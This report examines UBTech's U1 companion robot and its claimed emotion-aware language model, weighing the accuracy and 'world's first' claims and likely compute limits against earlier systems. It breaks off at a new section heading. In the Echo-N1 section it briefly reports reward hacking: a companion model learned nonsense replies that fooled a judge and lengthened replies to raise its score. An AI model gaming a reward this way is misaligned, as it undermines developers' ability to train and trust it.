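# UBTech's emotion-aware language model for the U1 companion robot

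## What is the U1, and what does UBTech say its language model can do?

The U1 is a life-size humanoid robot with silicone skin, which the Chinese company UBTech sells as a companion. It comes in male and female versions, holds conversations and keeps eye contact, but does no housework. UBTech unveiled it in Shenzhen on 30 June 2026. Cheng (2026), in *UBTech’s UWorld U1 tests demand for humanoid robots at home*, reports that the company presents an "emotion-aware" language model as the robot's core capability. UBTech also describes a memory system that is meant to follow the user for as long as the robot lasts. The company makes its main claims about both in a few sentences of a press release, and much of the later newspaper coverage of them is based on those sentences.

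### The company and the product

UBTech was founded in March 2012, is based in Shenzhen and trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Its full-size humanoids have so far worked mainly in factories, where the Walker S series moves bins and sorts parcels. The company also makes classroom robots, driverless logistics vehicles, lawnmowers and automatic cat litter boxes. According to UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), it sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of the year. These robots and related services brought in 590.3 million yuan, a little under half of its revenue, and the company lost 338.8 million yuan. With the U1, UBTech is trying to sell full-size humanoids to private buyers, under a new consumer brand called UWORLD.

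The U1 comes in three versions. *优必选推出三款超仿生人形机器人* (文, 2026) explains how they differ, and *China’s UBTECH Launches Humanlike U1 Robots, Surpasses 13,000 Orders* (eWeek, 2026) adds the prices outside China, which are much higher than in China.

| Version | What the buyer gets | Price in China | Price outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 Lite | Partial torso under 14 kg, with 24 powered degrees of freedom and a face that moves | 119,800 yuan (about $17,600) | $27,500 |
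| U1 Pro | Full body, with finer facial expressions and neck movement | 169,800 yuan | $35,000 |
| U1 Ultra | Full body that walks and dances, with more than 60 powered degrees of freedom | 880,000 yuan (female), 990,000 yuan (male) | Up to $179,995 |

A degree of freedom is one independent direction in which a joint can move. UBTech advertises 88 for the U1 series as a whole, well above the number that are powered in the Lite and perhaps also in the Ultra. The difference is presumably joints without motors. The company's other headline figures also cover the whole series, so they need to be read with some care.

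*优必选* (艾, 2026) points out that the U1 cannot cook or clean, and eWeek adds that it does not climb stairs or cross uneven ground. It runs for two to four hours on a charge, which UBTech defends as normal for a humanoid of this size. The company told the launch audience that capable all-round household robots are at least five to ten years away. It is therefore odd that its press release lists "premium domestic service applications" among the U1's uses without saying what the service would be.

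Staff at the launch told the South China Morning Post that UBTech sells the robot only to adults (Chang, 2026, *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China*). The company describes the product as emotional companionship and rejects the label of romantic partner. Children may still encounter it. UBTech plans to give away 100 customised U1s in 2026, each with the face and voice of a particular person, and it lists children growing up apart from one or both parents among the groups it wants to support. In the release, UBTech does not explain how this fits with the adults-only rule.

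### Dates and orders

Pre-orders opened on the Chinese shopping site JD.com on 2 June 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *UWORLD announces pre-sale of the world's first full-size bionic consumer humanoid robots*. The launch event followed on 30 June and the press release on 1 July. UBTech planned to ship the first robots on 16 September, according to TechNode's *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1* (2026). On 28 September the company told 杨 (2026), for *独家|仿生机器人交付延期？*, that deliveries had begun, but customer service at its own JD store said they had not.

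At the launch, UBTech announced 13,361 orders. This is the company's own count of orders backed by refundable deposits, not a sales figure. A pre-order on JD required a deposit of 3,000 yuan, and UBTech took these deposits for four weeks before it published any price. The balance was not due until 16 July. The deposit is 2.5 percent of the price of the cheapest version and 0.3 percent of the price of the most expensive. In mid-June, when there were nearly 4,000 orders, *机器人伴侣来了！10天预售3800台 搭载养成系情感大模型* (2026), in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, questioned how many would turn into purchases.

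The order count also rose quickly. 阿尔法工场's *优必选打起“感情牌”，赛博情感陪伴是一门好生意吗？* (2026) traces it from "over 5,000" before the event to "over 10,000" in founder and chief executive James Zhou's speech, and then to 13,361 in the product presentation later the same day. The last figure covers online and offline channels together. If the first covered only JD, part of the increase came from counting more channels. UBTech delivered 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, and its executives promised 10,000 U1s by the end of 2026. The company's August interim results announcement contains no order figure for the U1.

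### Two terms

A large language model, or LLM, is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots use LLMs to produce a likely continuation of a conversation, piece by piece, and further training steers the models towards useful replies. A plain language model receives only text, so when a user types "I'm fine", it has no tone of voice or facial expression to suggest otherwise.

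Emotion recognition means inferring a person's emotional state from their face, voice, words, posture or behaviour. Usually, a program receives a photograph, a recording or a passage of text and picks one label from a fixed list, such as "anger" or "joy". Nobody can observe the feeling directly, so the right label is harder to establish than it is for, say, recognising a car.

One program can do both jobs, because some language models accept images as well as text. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two families of these models, GPT-4 and Claude, scenes of conversations and asked them to name the characters' emotions from the pictures, the dialogue or both. The models showed early signs of an ability like that of human participants. Pictures helped them with compound emotions but somewhat hindered them with basic ones. So a company can build an emotion-aware language model in at least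 two ways. It can attach a separate recogniser that passes a label such as "sad" to the language model, or it can let the language model recognise the signs of emotion itself. Either way, the reply to "I'm fine" could depend on how the user looked or sounded while saying it.

### The claims in UBTech's words

UBTECH (2026), as the company spells its name in the press release, makes five claims about the U1's software that matter here.

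UBTech calls the model "the world's first emotion-aware LLM designed for long-term companionship". The last four words narrow the claim considerably. UBTech claims to be the first to combine emotion recognition with companionship in this way, not the first to build a model that recognises emotions or a companion chatbot. It names no rival products that it compared. *陪伴型”超仿生人形机器人首发订单量破万* (刁, 2026), a report for China Science Daily, gives the Chinese wording, which has the same qualifier but calls the model a 情感大模型, literally a "large emotion model", and doesn't mention language.

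UBTech also says the model is "capable of recognizing more than 20 fine-grained emotional states". Fine-grained means narrower than the six or seven basic emotions, such as anger, fear and joy, that many recognition systems use. Embarrassment and the feeling of having been wronged would be examples. The Chinese text has 20余种, "twenty-odd kinds", so the number is probably in the low twenties.

UBTech says it does this "with an accuracy rate exceeding 90%". Accuracy usually means the share of test cases in which the system's answer matches the one the testers count as correct. UBTech gives a single figure for all the emotions together and does not identify the test.

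UBTech's claim about memory is vaguer. The company writes that its Agent Memory OS, "a cross-temporal memory system", should "establish a persistent digital life framework". Cheng says more concretely that the system lets the robot continuously record, understand and respond to changes in the user's condition over the life of the product. The claim comes with no figures for how long the memory has worked or how often it errs. UBTech also says that the model can recognise emotions, but only that it designed the memory system to persist. Stating an intention is reasonable here, since no customer had yet owned the robot.

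Finally, UBTech promises care without a wake word, the fixed phrase (such as "Hey Siri") that a user says to get a voice assistant's attention. A "proactive care engine" monitors the surroundings, and the robot determines when to step in. 刁 describes this as 看眼色, a Chinese expression for reading other people's faces for cues about how to behave. The robot therefore has to be sensing the room before anyone speaks to it.

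UBTech adds that the software has two parts, a fast one that reacts within 500 milliseconds and a slower, much larger one for reasoning.

### How the claims changed in the press

Some outlets altered the figures. Stuff (2026), a South African technology site, wrote that the robot can recognise "up to twenty" emotional states, which turns UBTech's minimum into a maximum. It also merged two separate claims by writing that the robot responds to those emotions in 500 milliseconds "with a claimed 90% accuracy". In the release, the 500 milliseconds refers to the fast response system and the accuracy refers to emotion recognition. eWeek kept "over 20" but changed "exceeding 90%" to "90% accuracy". It also dropped "fine-grained", and the claim is much less remarkable without that word.

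These are small errors, and Stuff at least told readers it would believe the claim when it saw it. Omitting the source of a claim is more serious. *全尺寸超仿生人形机器人发布* (聂, 罗 and 何, 2026), in Science and Technology Daily, states as fact that the U1 carries the world's first such model and that its accuracy is above 90 percent, without attributing either claim to UBTech. 刁 does much the same. But *能做心理疗愈 颜值帅气大方 优必选超仿生人形机器人订单破万* (杜, 2026) and Cheng attribute the figures to Michael Tam, the UBTech executive who runs UWORLD.

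All three of these Chinese reports describe the model in the same words and in the same order, so the journalists presumably worked from a text supplied by the company. The 90 percent figure is a single claim by the company, though a reader who sees it in two science newspapers could easily mistake it for a research finding with some independent support.

### What UBTech has not disclosed

To judge that figure, an outsider would need several things that UBTech provides neither in the press release nor in the interim results announcement:

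- The full list of emotions. Twenty states that lie close together are much harder to tell apart than twenty that do not.
- The test data. Actors' recordings, film clips, typed messages and real conversations with a U1 would be very different tests.
- The people in the test: how many there were, their ages and languages, and whether the model had already learned from recordings of the same people.
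- The scoring rule, including who decided on the correct answer and whether rare emotions counted as much as common ones.
- The signals the model used (face, voice, words or all of these), and which of the three versions of the robot UBTech tested, if it used a robot at all.
- A technical paper, or the name of anyone outside the company who has repeated the test.

UBTech is more forthcoming about other parts of its business. In its interim announcement, it reports a modest 75 percent laboratory success rate for robots that load and unload materials. It also says its software ranked first on Libero, a public benchmark for robot control, and that it has published the code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of Thinker, the model behind its industrial robots, so that other developers can download and test it.

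UBTech writes much less about the U1's model in its results announcement. It refers to "emotionally resonant foundation models", an "emotional interaction large model" and an "emotional resonance large model", without making clear whether these are one system or several. It gives no accuracy figure for any of them and mentions no published weights. This does not show that the 90 percent figure is wrong, since a results announcement is written for investors and need not describe every test. UBTech does say that it will keep working on the model's long-term memory, natural interaction and personalised companionship.

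## How would the robot turn a face and a voice into a reply?

If a U1's owner comes home late and says "I'm fine" in a flat voice, the robot's software has to detect that the voice doesn't match the words in order to answer well. UBTech has said a fair amount about what the robot senses and how its face moves when it talks, but much less about how the software estimates an emotion and chooses a reply. The best guide to those steps is other developers' published work.

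Wang's 2025 conference paper, *An LLM-Based Interaction System with Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Self-Learning Mechanism*, sets out a complete design of this kind for an electronic pet. A language model connects the pet's camera and microphone to its moving body and synthetic voice. This is close to UBTech's description of the U1, but the U1 may work differently at any step the company has not explained.

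### One exchange, step by step

UBTech has described the U1's sensing in outline. In *热点回应丨“赛博伴侣”走进现实了？*, a report for Science and Technology Daily, 罗 (2026) writes that the robot has binocular vision (two cameras set apart like eyes). In *1.3万人抢着下单的优必选机器人 原来只卖“情绪价值”，连“仿生”都差点意思*, 顾 (2026) reports a claim from the launch that built-in sensors detect the user's heartbeat during a hug. A racing heart could be a clue to emotion, but UBTech does not say whether the emotion model uses heartbeat data.

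Because the U1 needs no wake word, its software also has to work out whether the owner is talking to the robot or to somebody on the phone, and when the sentence has ended. Voice assistants commonly detect the end of a sentence by waiting for a short silence, which adds to the delay before they reply.

The robot would next turn the recordings into a form that a program can compare. An encoder does this by converting an image, a sound or a sentence into a list of numbers that captures what matters for the task. UBTech does not mention encoders, but 罗 calls the U1's model multimodal, meaning that it handles more than one kind of signal, so the model must have some equivalent.

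In Wang's design, the camera takes 15 pictures a second, and an image network sorts the facial expression into one of seven classes: happy, sad, angry, disgusted, afraid, surprised or normal. The network learned these classes from AffectNet, a collection of labelled face photographs. Meanwhile, a speech recogniser transcribes the words, and a separate analysis of the voice estimates how strong the emotion is.

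The software then has to combine signals that disagree, because the words are positive, the face may be neutral and the voice is low. It could join the lists of numbers and let a trained network weigh them, or it could let each recogniser make its own guess and then apply a rule. Wang chose a rule that gives the voice priority over the face and flags the case for checking. That would work for the owner in this example, but not for somebody who has a cold or always speaks in a monotone. UBTech has not said how the U1 resolves such conflicts.

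The result is an emotion estimate, such as "sad". UBTech's claim of more than 20 emotional states refers to this output, but the company does not describe how the estimate reaches the language model. In Wang's design, the software writes it into the prompt, the text that the language model receives. The prompt might list the emotion as sad, the surroundings as cold and rainy, and the user's preferred style as gentle, followed by the user's words, "I'm fine". Wang's pet has sensors for temperature, light and noise, and can recognise an umbrella. A real companion would presumably also add information from past conversations.

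The language model can now write a reply, perhaps "Long day? You don't have to talk about it." Wang's model returns a line of speech and an action, which it can build from a library of 50 basic movements. UBTech says in its interim results that its interaction model is capable of "active empathetic dialogue" in several personas. This describes what the replies should be like but not how the model produces them.

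UBTech has said most about the last step, in which the robot speaks and moves its face. A speech synthesiser turns the text into sound, other software works out the matching mouth shapes, and small motors pull the silicone into place. The face has 19 powered degrees of freedom and can form more than 30 small expressions. Jiao Jichao, the UBTech vice-president who heads its humanoid robot research institute, said that the head alone has 2,000 to 3,000 parts.

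Jiao also said that UBTech could not collect large amounts of user data for privacy reasons, so it generated many digital humans in simulation and used them to match the robot's facial expressions to speech. A steel mechanism covered in elastic silicone skin moves quite differently from the simulation, and the company had to collect a lot more data to correct for this. Jiao did not tell 罗 what data the software learned from to read the user's face.

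### A label or the recording itself

A weakness of Wang's design is that the language model receives only a one-word label for the voice, not the voice itself. If the label is wrong, the model has little other evidence of how the owner feels. A prompt with the label "happy" and the words "I'm fine" would probably lead to a cheerful reply. Even a correct label leaves out details such as a sigh, a pause before "fine" or the owner looking away.

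Wang's experiments do not test this weakness, because Wang assumed that the perception software had labeled each user correctly. Wang invented 35 users, gave each one ready-made labels, and had GPT-4 write the pet's responses. The version that received the emotion, the surroundings and the user's preferences produced 22 different actions, and emotional words made up 28 percent of its replies. A version that received only the emotion produced 14 actions and 19 percent emotional words, and a set of fixed rules produced 9 actions and 12 percent. Adding the surroundings and preferences therefore does seem to change the replies, although it is not obvious that more emotional words are better, since a tired person might prefer fewer.

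A correct label did not guarantee a good reply either. When the user was disgusted, the emotion-only version had the pet grimace and move away, which Wang concedes could make the user feel worse. UBTech's accuracy figure measures only how well emotions are recognised, not how well the robot responds to them.

The alternative is to give the recording to a single multimodal model. Such a model cuts an image into patches and a sound into short slices, converts each piece into numbers, and processes them together with the words. It doesn't have to reduce the owner's tone to one word first. SenseNova's U1, a family of models unrelated to UBTech's robot despite the name, works this way for pictures and text. It does without the adapters that many earlier systems needed to translate an image encoder's output for the language model. However, its developers describe only vision and language, and the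 main clue in this example is in the sound.

A single model could in principle weigh the sigh against the words and conclude that the owner is tired, not sad. But it needs more computing power and is harder to check than a separate recogniser, where developers can count how often the label is right. UBTech's figure of over 90 percent implies that its system names emotions at some point. This is only weak evidence for a separate recogniser, because testers can also ask a multimodal model to name the emotion and score its answer.

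### The fast brain and the slow brain

UBTech calls the two parts of the U1's software a fast brain and a slow brain. Its press release describes the fast brain, which reacts in 500 milliseconds, as an "intuitive response system". The slow brain uses models with hundreds of billions of parameters (weights). After the launch, 顾 described the pair somewhat differently, as providing instant reactions and long-term memory. The two accounts are compatible if the large models also use what the robot has stored.

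UBTech does not explain how the fast and slow brains work together. In the example, the fast brain might turn the head towards the owner and say "You're back!" while the slow brain interprets the flat voice. Presumably the robot has both so that it can give a short, safe reaction while it prepares a better one. But if the fast brain responds only to the owner's words and produces a broad smile, the smile will not fit the sympathetic reply that follows a second or two later.

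It is also unclear what the 500 milliseconds include. The measurement could start at the owner's last syllable, or only once the software has decided that the sentence is over. It could end at the robot's first blink or at its first word. If the measurement starts at the last syllable and the software waits for 400 milliseconds of silence before deciding that the sentence is over, 100 milliseconds remain for everything else. Wang reports delays of up to 600 milliseconds from combining the signals, which would exceed UBTech's figure. I would not rely on Wang's figure, though, because Wang ran the tests offline and does not explain where it comes from.

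### What fits on the chip

Press reports seem to contradict one another about where the software runs. Chang reports that the emotional model runs locally on the RK3588, a processor from the Chinese company Rockchip, and that user data stays on the robot. Other launch coverage places the slow brain in the cloud and puts the robot's computing power at over 200 TOPS (trillion operations per second, a common measure for AI chips).

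The RK3588 is far below 200 TOPS. CNX Software's *Rockchip RK3588 datasheet available, SBC’s coming soon* lists 6 TOPS for the chip's AI accelerator and a maximum of 32 gigabytes of memory. Rockchip (2022) gives the same 6 TOPS in the manual for one of its boards.

Memory is the simplest test of what such a chip can run, because a model's parameters normally have to sit in memory while it works. Developers often compress each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, so 100 billion parameters would take up 50 gigabytes. That is over one and a half times the most memory an RK3588 can have, and the operating system and camera software need memory too. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, which reduces computation but not the memory they need.

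One hundred billion parameters is also the most generous reading of the claim. The English press release says "hundreds of billions", which would need at least 100 gigabytes. *最高99万！优必选机器人卖爆，但实机有落差* (2026), an article by 雷达财经 on a self-publishing platform, gives the Chinese wording as 千亿级, "on the order of a hundred billion". To fit even one hundred billion parameters into 32 gigabytes, UBTech would have to compress each one to less than 2.6 bits, and the lowest precision that Rockchip lists for the chip is 4 bits.

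Speed supports the same conclusion. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs about two operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) it reads. A prompt with the owner's words, an emotion label and some instructions about the robot's character might be 500 tokens long. The times below assume the chip works at its full rated speed, which real systems rarely reach.

| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits each | Time to read 500 tokens at 6 TOPS | Time to read 500 tokens at 200 TOPS |
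|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.5 GB | 0.5 seconds | 0.015 seconds |
| 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 1.2 seconds | 0.035 seconds |
| 100 billion | 50 GB | 17 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

So the model that Chang reports on the RK3588 cannot be the slow brain, but it could be something much smaller. AutoCore (2025), a supplier of robot software, advertises a platform that pairs an RK3588 with an extra AI card to reach 26 TOPS and run models of 3 to 7 billion parameters without the cloud. On the RK3588 alone, a model of 3 billion parameters would use up the whole half second processing the prompt, unless the software had processed the unchanging parts beforehand. The fast brain is therefore probably a small language model, or something simpler, such as an emotion recogniser with a stock of prepared reactions.

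The 200 TOPS may belong only to the most expensive version, the Ultra. 雷达财经 lists the Ultra's computer as "arm64+NVIDIA Jetson Orin" and says it has more computing power than the other versions. Jetson Orin is a line of Nvidia computers for robots and similar machines. The RK3588 is itself an arm64 chip, so the Ultra could contain both, and then Chang's report and the 200 TOPS figure would both be correct. This is a guess based on a weak source. If it is right, people who ordered on JD, where only the Pro was on offer in early July, would not get the 200 TOPS. Even an Ultra would need more than 50 gigabytes of memory to hold the slow brain, and the TOPS figure doesn't show how much memory it has.

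UBTech's statements allow for some cloud processing. In its press release, the company promises "local-first processing" and "minimal cloud dependency". In its interim results, it lists "edge-cloud collaborative intelligence" among the U1's technologies, where "edge" means the device itself. 顾 also reports that users could talk to the robot in a phone app from launch day, well before the first delivery date. Such an app normally relies on a model on the company's servers.

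The robot most likely handles recognition and quick reactions itself and relies on the remote slow brain for harder replies. If so, Chang's report that user data stays on the device is incomplete, because the owner's words, or at least a summary of them, have to leave the house whenever the slow brain answers. UBTech could still truthfully say that it stores data only on the robot if it deleted them from its servers straight afterwards.

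How much data leaves the robot depends on whether it sends the cloud a label or a recording. With a label, the pictures and sound can stay on the robot while the cloud receives a few lines of text. A large multimodal model in the cloud would need the recording itself. UBTech does not say which the robot sends. According to 雷达财经, the company's principle is to process data locally first and upload it only when necessary, so much depends on what counts as necessary. I expect long and difficult conversations to need the large model most often, and owners would most want to keep those conversations at home.

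### What reporters saw at the launch

Accounts of the robot in action differ. In UBTech's exhibition area, 罗 found that the U1 talked without any delay and that its blinks, head turns and small expressions looked natural. A reporter for the Chinese technology site Zhidx, also on site, noticed pauses before replies and lips out of step with the speech. 顾, who watched the stream, found the speech fluent but the faces clearly stiff. UBTech's Michael Tam had put the U1's lifelikeness at over 90 percent, a figure the company also uses for the robot's emotion recognition and for the share of basic human movements it can copy.

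The reporters watched different things. 顾 described demonstration footage in which two robots sit on a sofa and chat with an elderly person. A company can rehearse or edit such a scene, so the fluent speech is poor evidence of how quickly a U1 would answer a stranger. The stiff faces are stronger evidence, since UBTech had good reason to choose flattering footage.

罗 and the Zhidx reporter both saw real robots, but they may have seen different ones and asked different questions. The robot can give a prepared answer at once, but it has to send an open question to the slow brain. If the slow brain is in the cloud, the delay also depends on the network, which can be unreliable in a crowded hall. One would therefore expect such a system to pause in some conversations and not in others.

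The network is a less obvious explanation for a mismatch between the lips and the speech. UBTech claims that the lips follow the speech to within 20 milliseconds, about half the length of a film frame, which few people would notice. If the Zhidx reporter could see a mismatch, it was probably much longer. Software can cancel a constant delay by starting the motors slightly early, because it has the robot's sentence before the robot says it. A delay that varies is harder to cancel, and stretchy silicone could well cause one. UBTech credits the 20 milliseconds to the system that drives the expressions and its controller, so the figure may cover only the time until the motors receive their command, not the time the motors and skin take to move.

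## Is it the world's first emotion-aware language model for companionship?

UBTech's model is probably not the world's first emotion-aware language model for companionship, if those words have their usual meaning. By 2018 Microsoft had a companion chatbot that tracked its users' emotions. In December 2025 NatureSelect, a company that builds AI companions for Chinese users, described a large language model it had trained specifically for emotional companionship.

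UBTech's claim has three parts: the system is a large language model, it takes account of emotion, and its makers designed it for long-term companionship. Only an earlier system with all three features would disprove the claim. In the press release, UBTech makes a separate claim about the robot's body, calling the U1 the first full-size "ultra-bionic" humanoid designed for mass production. Kyodo News PR Wire's *China's UBTECH unveils full-sized ultra-bionic humanoid robot U1 series* gives the model's name as Resonance-LM and calls it an empathetic large model "designed for sustained companionship".

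In the release, UBTECH offers no grounds for the word "first" and doesn't define "emotion-aware". Michael Tam gives no grounds either in the remarks Huang Nan reports for the Chinese business site 36Kr. UBTECH discusses the U1's model in its interim results but doesn't repeat the claim there. The only way to test the claim is therefore to look at what other developers had already built.

### Emotion-reading companions before large language models

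SoftBank, the Japanese telecommunications group, used a similar slogan twelve years earlier. In June 2014 it announced Pepper, "the world's first personal robot that can read emotions" (SoftBank, 2014). Pepper estimated emotions from facial expressions and tone of voice. Bruno Maisonnier, whose French company Aldebaran developed it with SoftBank, spoke of robots as "kind and emotional companions". By the time sales began a year later, SoftBank had also given Pepper artificial emotions (SoftBank, 2015). It acted happy when praised and scared when the lights went down.

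The doubts about Pepper were similar. In *Pepper the emotional robot may just make you angry*, Hawes (2014) said it was unclear how the robot recognised emotions, and guessed that it made shallow connections, such as linking a frown with sadness. Hawes also doubted that one response would suit everybody, since a cheerful song might comfort one owner and infuriate another.

Pepper does not disprove UBTech's claim, because large language models like today's did not exist in 2014. It does show that the U1 is not the first companion robot to respond to emotion. UBTech did not say it was, but a hurried reader could easily think so.

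XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft released in China in May 2014, comes closer. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) write in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that it was designed mainly as a companion "with which users form long-term, emotional connections". UBTech relies on almost the same qualifier. Microsoft counted over 660 million XiaoIce users. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) treats recognising emotion and following how it changes during a conversation as a requirement for any chatbot of this type.

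XiaoIce's software first rewrote each message so it made sense on its own, for example by replacing "him" with the name of the singer under discussion. It then labelled the topic, the user's intention and opinion, and one of five emotions, such as happy, sad or angry. It added available details about the user's age, job and interests, and drew up a matching list of qualities the reply should have.

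XiaoIce usually took its reply from a database of stored conversations. The software retrieved up to 400 candidates, a neural network wrote up to 20 more, and a ranking program chose among them. XiaoIce had used about 70 percent of its replies before. The neural network wrote text word by word, as an LLM does, but it was a recurrent network, an older and more limited design. XiaoIce therefore fits the emotion and companionship parts of UBTech's claim, but it lacks a large language model.

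### Language models that recognise emotion

By mid-2024 researchers had combined emotion recognition with a large language model. In *Emotion-LLaMA*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA 2, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta had released for others to use, to name and explain the emotions of people in video clips.

Their system has four encoders, one each for still facial expressions, facial movement over time, the whole scene and the voice. A small trained layer converts each encoder's output into the format that the language model uses for words, so the model does not depend on a one-word label.

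Some evidence supports this design. The paper compares two versions of another video model, VideoChat. The version that received the pictures in the language model's own format scored 5.65 out of 10 for naming emotions, compared with 3.94 for the version that received a written description.

The training also took few resources. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues adjusted only 34 million parameters, about half a percent of the total, which took around 20 hours on four graphics processors. Most of the resources had gone into building the models they started from. Any robot company with competent engineers could have attempted the same thing two years before the U1's launch, so it would be surprising if UBTech were the first to build an emotion-aware LLM of any kind.

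Emotion-LLaMA describes what somebody feels but does not try to make them feel better, so it is not a companion. Its developers trained and tested it on clips, largely from films and television. Hume AI, an American company, went further in the same year with a voice assistant that adapts to the user's tone. Hume called the underlying model an "empathic large language model", but sold it as a general voice interface for other companies' products.

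### Training a model to be a companion

Echo-N1 is the strongest counterexample, because its makers set out to train a language model for companionship. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail, which gives some idea of what "designed for long-term companionship" can mean in practice.

They began with Qwen3-32B, a general language model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, and trained it further on example conversations. In some of these, one AI played the companion and another the user, while a third decided every five turns whether to change the subject. In others, pairs of people chatted for four or five days, so the examples followed them from first introductions to some familiarity.

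The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, receives a score for each and gradually shifts towards the kind that score well. A program cannot check whether a reply is comforting the way it can check a mathematical answer, so the developers trained two separate models, called reward models, to score the replies.

The humanlike reward model estimates whether a person or a machine wrote the reply. The developers first tried leading general models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude were right only 42 to 51 percent of the time, about the same as chance. The developers' own judges reached around 90 percent. One of these assessed each reply without the preceding conversation, and the companion model soon learned to score well with replies that sounded natural but made little sense. The developers therefore used a judge that also reads the conversation, even though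 it caught far fewer of the machine-written replies that were hardest to detect.

The empathy reward model has a harder task, since people want different things. A user who normally likes enthusiastic replies may prefer calm, practical advice in a stressful week, and may not realise this if asked. The judge therefore infers from the recent conversation what this user needs now. It then compares the companion's reply with a reference reply of middling quality, which Gemini wrote, and gives a reward only if the companion's is better. The developers add the two rewards together:

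R_total = R_empathy + R_humanlike

Comparing replies with a reference makes it harder for the model to raise its score without improving its replies. When the developers tried a reward model that only gave each reply a number, longer replies scored higher, so the companion learned to lengthen its replies until they reached the limit.

For the main test, the developers wrote 30 scenarios in which an AI played a user in distress for 12 to 45 turns. Gemini judged whether each reply helped or hindered the user in understanding the problem, feeling understood and becoming ready to act. Echo-N1 succeeded in about 47 percent of the scenarios, compared with none for the model it started from and about 13 percent for Doubao 1.5 Character, a much larger commercial model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and a larger Qwen model, which did not have Echo-N1's special training, all did better than Echo-N1.

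The improvement over the original model is large, but I would be cautious about it because the developers devised the test, no real users took part, and Gemini both wrote the replies that Echo-N1 had to beat in training and graded the final test. The general models' success also matters for UBTech's claim, because being the first specialised model is less of an achievement if a good general model can comfort people better.

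However, the model's score fell from 45 to 35 on the developers' own test of whether a model stays in character, keeps track of time and remembers the previous 15 rounds of conversation. The developers mainly blame the first stage of training, in which companion conversations made up under 5 percent of the examples. A good companion needs to remember what its owner said recently as well as sympathise, so UBTech would need to test for both.

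XiaoIce's developers instead optimised for the number of turns in a conversation, averaged over months, which rewards a chatbot for keeping people talking. When they added the module that recognises emotions, in 2018, the number of active users on the social network Weibo rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, but conversations did not become significantly longer. What UBTech rewarded its model for probably matters more to a buyer than whether the model was the first, but the company has not said what it was.

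### Emotion-aware robots before the U1

Other developers had also put this kind of software into robots. Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University (XJTLU) and the company Mind with Heart Robotics developed An'an, a panda cub robot. According to XJTLU's *‘Cyber panda’ to offer emotional support* (February 2026), An'an infers a person's state of mind from vocal tones and facial expressions and builds an emotional profile of each user over time. It can also act unprompted, for instance by playing nostalgic music when a nursing home resident has sat listlessly for too long. UBTech promised much the same from its "proactive care engine" five months later.

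The developers trained An'an's AI on tens of thousands of long conversations. It may well be a language model, but the university does not call it one, so An'an is not conclusive evidence on whether UBTech's model is the first.

An'an was not unusual. In a newspaper report on the August 2025 World Robot Conference in Beijing, Liu (2025) wrote that large models determined how the companion robots there behaved, and that the robots built up a profile of the user, recognised emotions and chose a suitable expression in response. This is a general description of a trade fair, and exhibitors tend to exaggerate, but it suggests that combining a large model with emotion recognition was already a familiar selling point. Wang's 2025 design for an electronic pet has the same features.

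### What could still be first

| System | Large language model? | Takes account of emotion? | Meant for long-term companionship? | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper (2014) | No | Yes, from face and voice | Household companion | Robot, 121 cm tall |
| XiaoIce (2014, emotion module 2018) | No | Yes, from the conversation | Yes | None |
| Emotion-LLaMA (2024) | Yes | Yes, from face, voice and words | No | None |
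| Echo-N1 (2025) | Yes | Yes, from the conversation | Companionship, but tested for at most 45 turns | None |
| An'an (2026) | Not stated | Yes, from face and voice | Yes | Robot panda cub |

Echo-N1 disproves the claim as most people would understand it. UBTech could reply that "emotion-aware" should mean recognising emotions from the face and voice, whereas Echo-N1 works from written conversation. That distinction is reasonable for a robot, but it isn't in the release, and Wang's design would still be an earlier example on paper.

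UBTech could also stress the word "long-term". NatureSelect's longest example conversations lasted five days, and a U1 is supposed to keep its owner company for years. But UBTech had no evidence of such a relationship before the first deliveries either, and Microsoft had the same intention in 2014, so intention alone would not make UBTech's model the first. UBTech may have finished its model before NatureSelect published Echo-N1, but the release gives no date for the model.

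The claim is most likely to be true if it is narrowed to say that the U1 is the first mass-produced, full-size humanoid companion with a language model that responds to its owner's emotions. None of the systems in the table meets that description. But the American company Realbotix was showing a full-size companion robot with conversational AI in January 2025, so UBTech would have to explain how the U1 differs. The difference might be the scale of production, which has little to do with the language model.

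## Can twenty emotions be told apart?

When UBTech announced that the U1 could recognise more than 20 emotional states, Stuff wrote "We'll believe that when we see it". That sentence follows claims about the number of emotions, the response time and the accuracy, so it is unclear which one the site doubted. Other commentators were also sceptical, but mostly about something else.

In *UBTech just introduced its first full-size Ultra-Bionic humanoid robot*, a TechRadar column, Ulanoff (2026) gave a "hard no" to robot replicas of loved ones, not to the emotion recognition. Humanoid.guide's *UBTech unveils U1 humanoids for companion robot market* questioned the reported accuracy, calling it a "company reported metric" with no described test behind it. 顾 accepted that companion robots can identify emotions but objected that they have none of their own. In *靠“硅胶娃娃”破圈，优必选急了？*, 罗镇昊 (2026) thought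 that many smart-home devices could do what UBTech had demonstrated. The closest to a technical objection is 第一财经's *当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026), a report on emotion recognition in general from a July trade fair. It describes the technology as still in an early stage and says that background noise and the way people express themselves affect the results.

None of them questioned the figure of twenty. It could be wrong because people might not have that many distinct emotions, might have them without showing them, or might show them in ways an observer can't name. Research gives fairly good support to UBTech's view of what people feel, but much less to the idea that a camera and a microphone can identify which of twenty emotions a particular person is feeling at a particular time.

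### How many emotions do people have?

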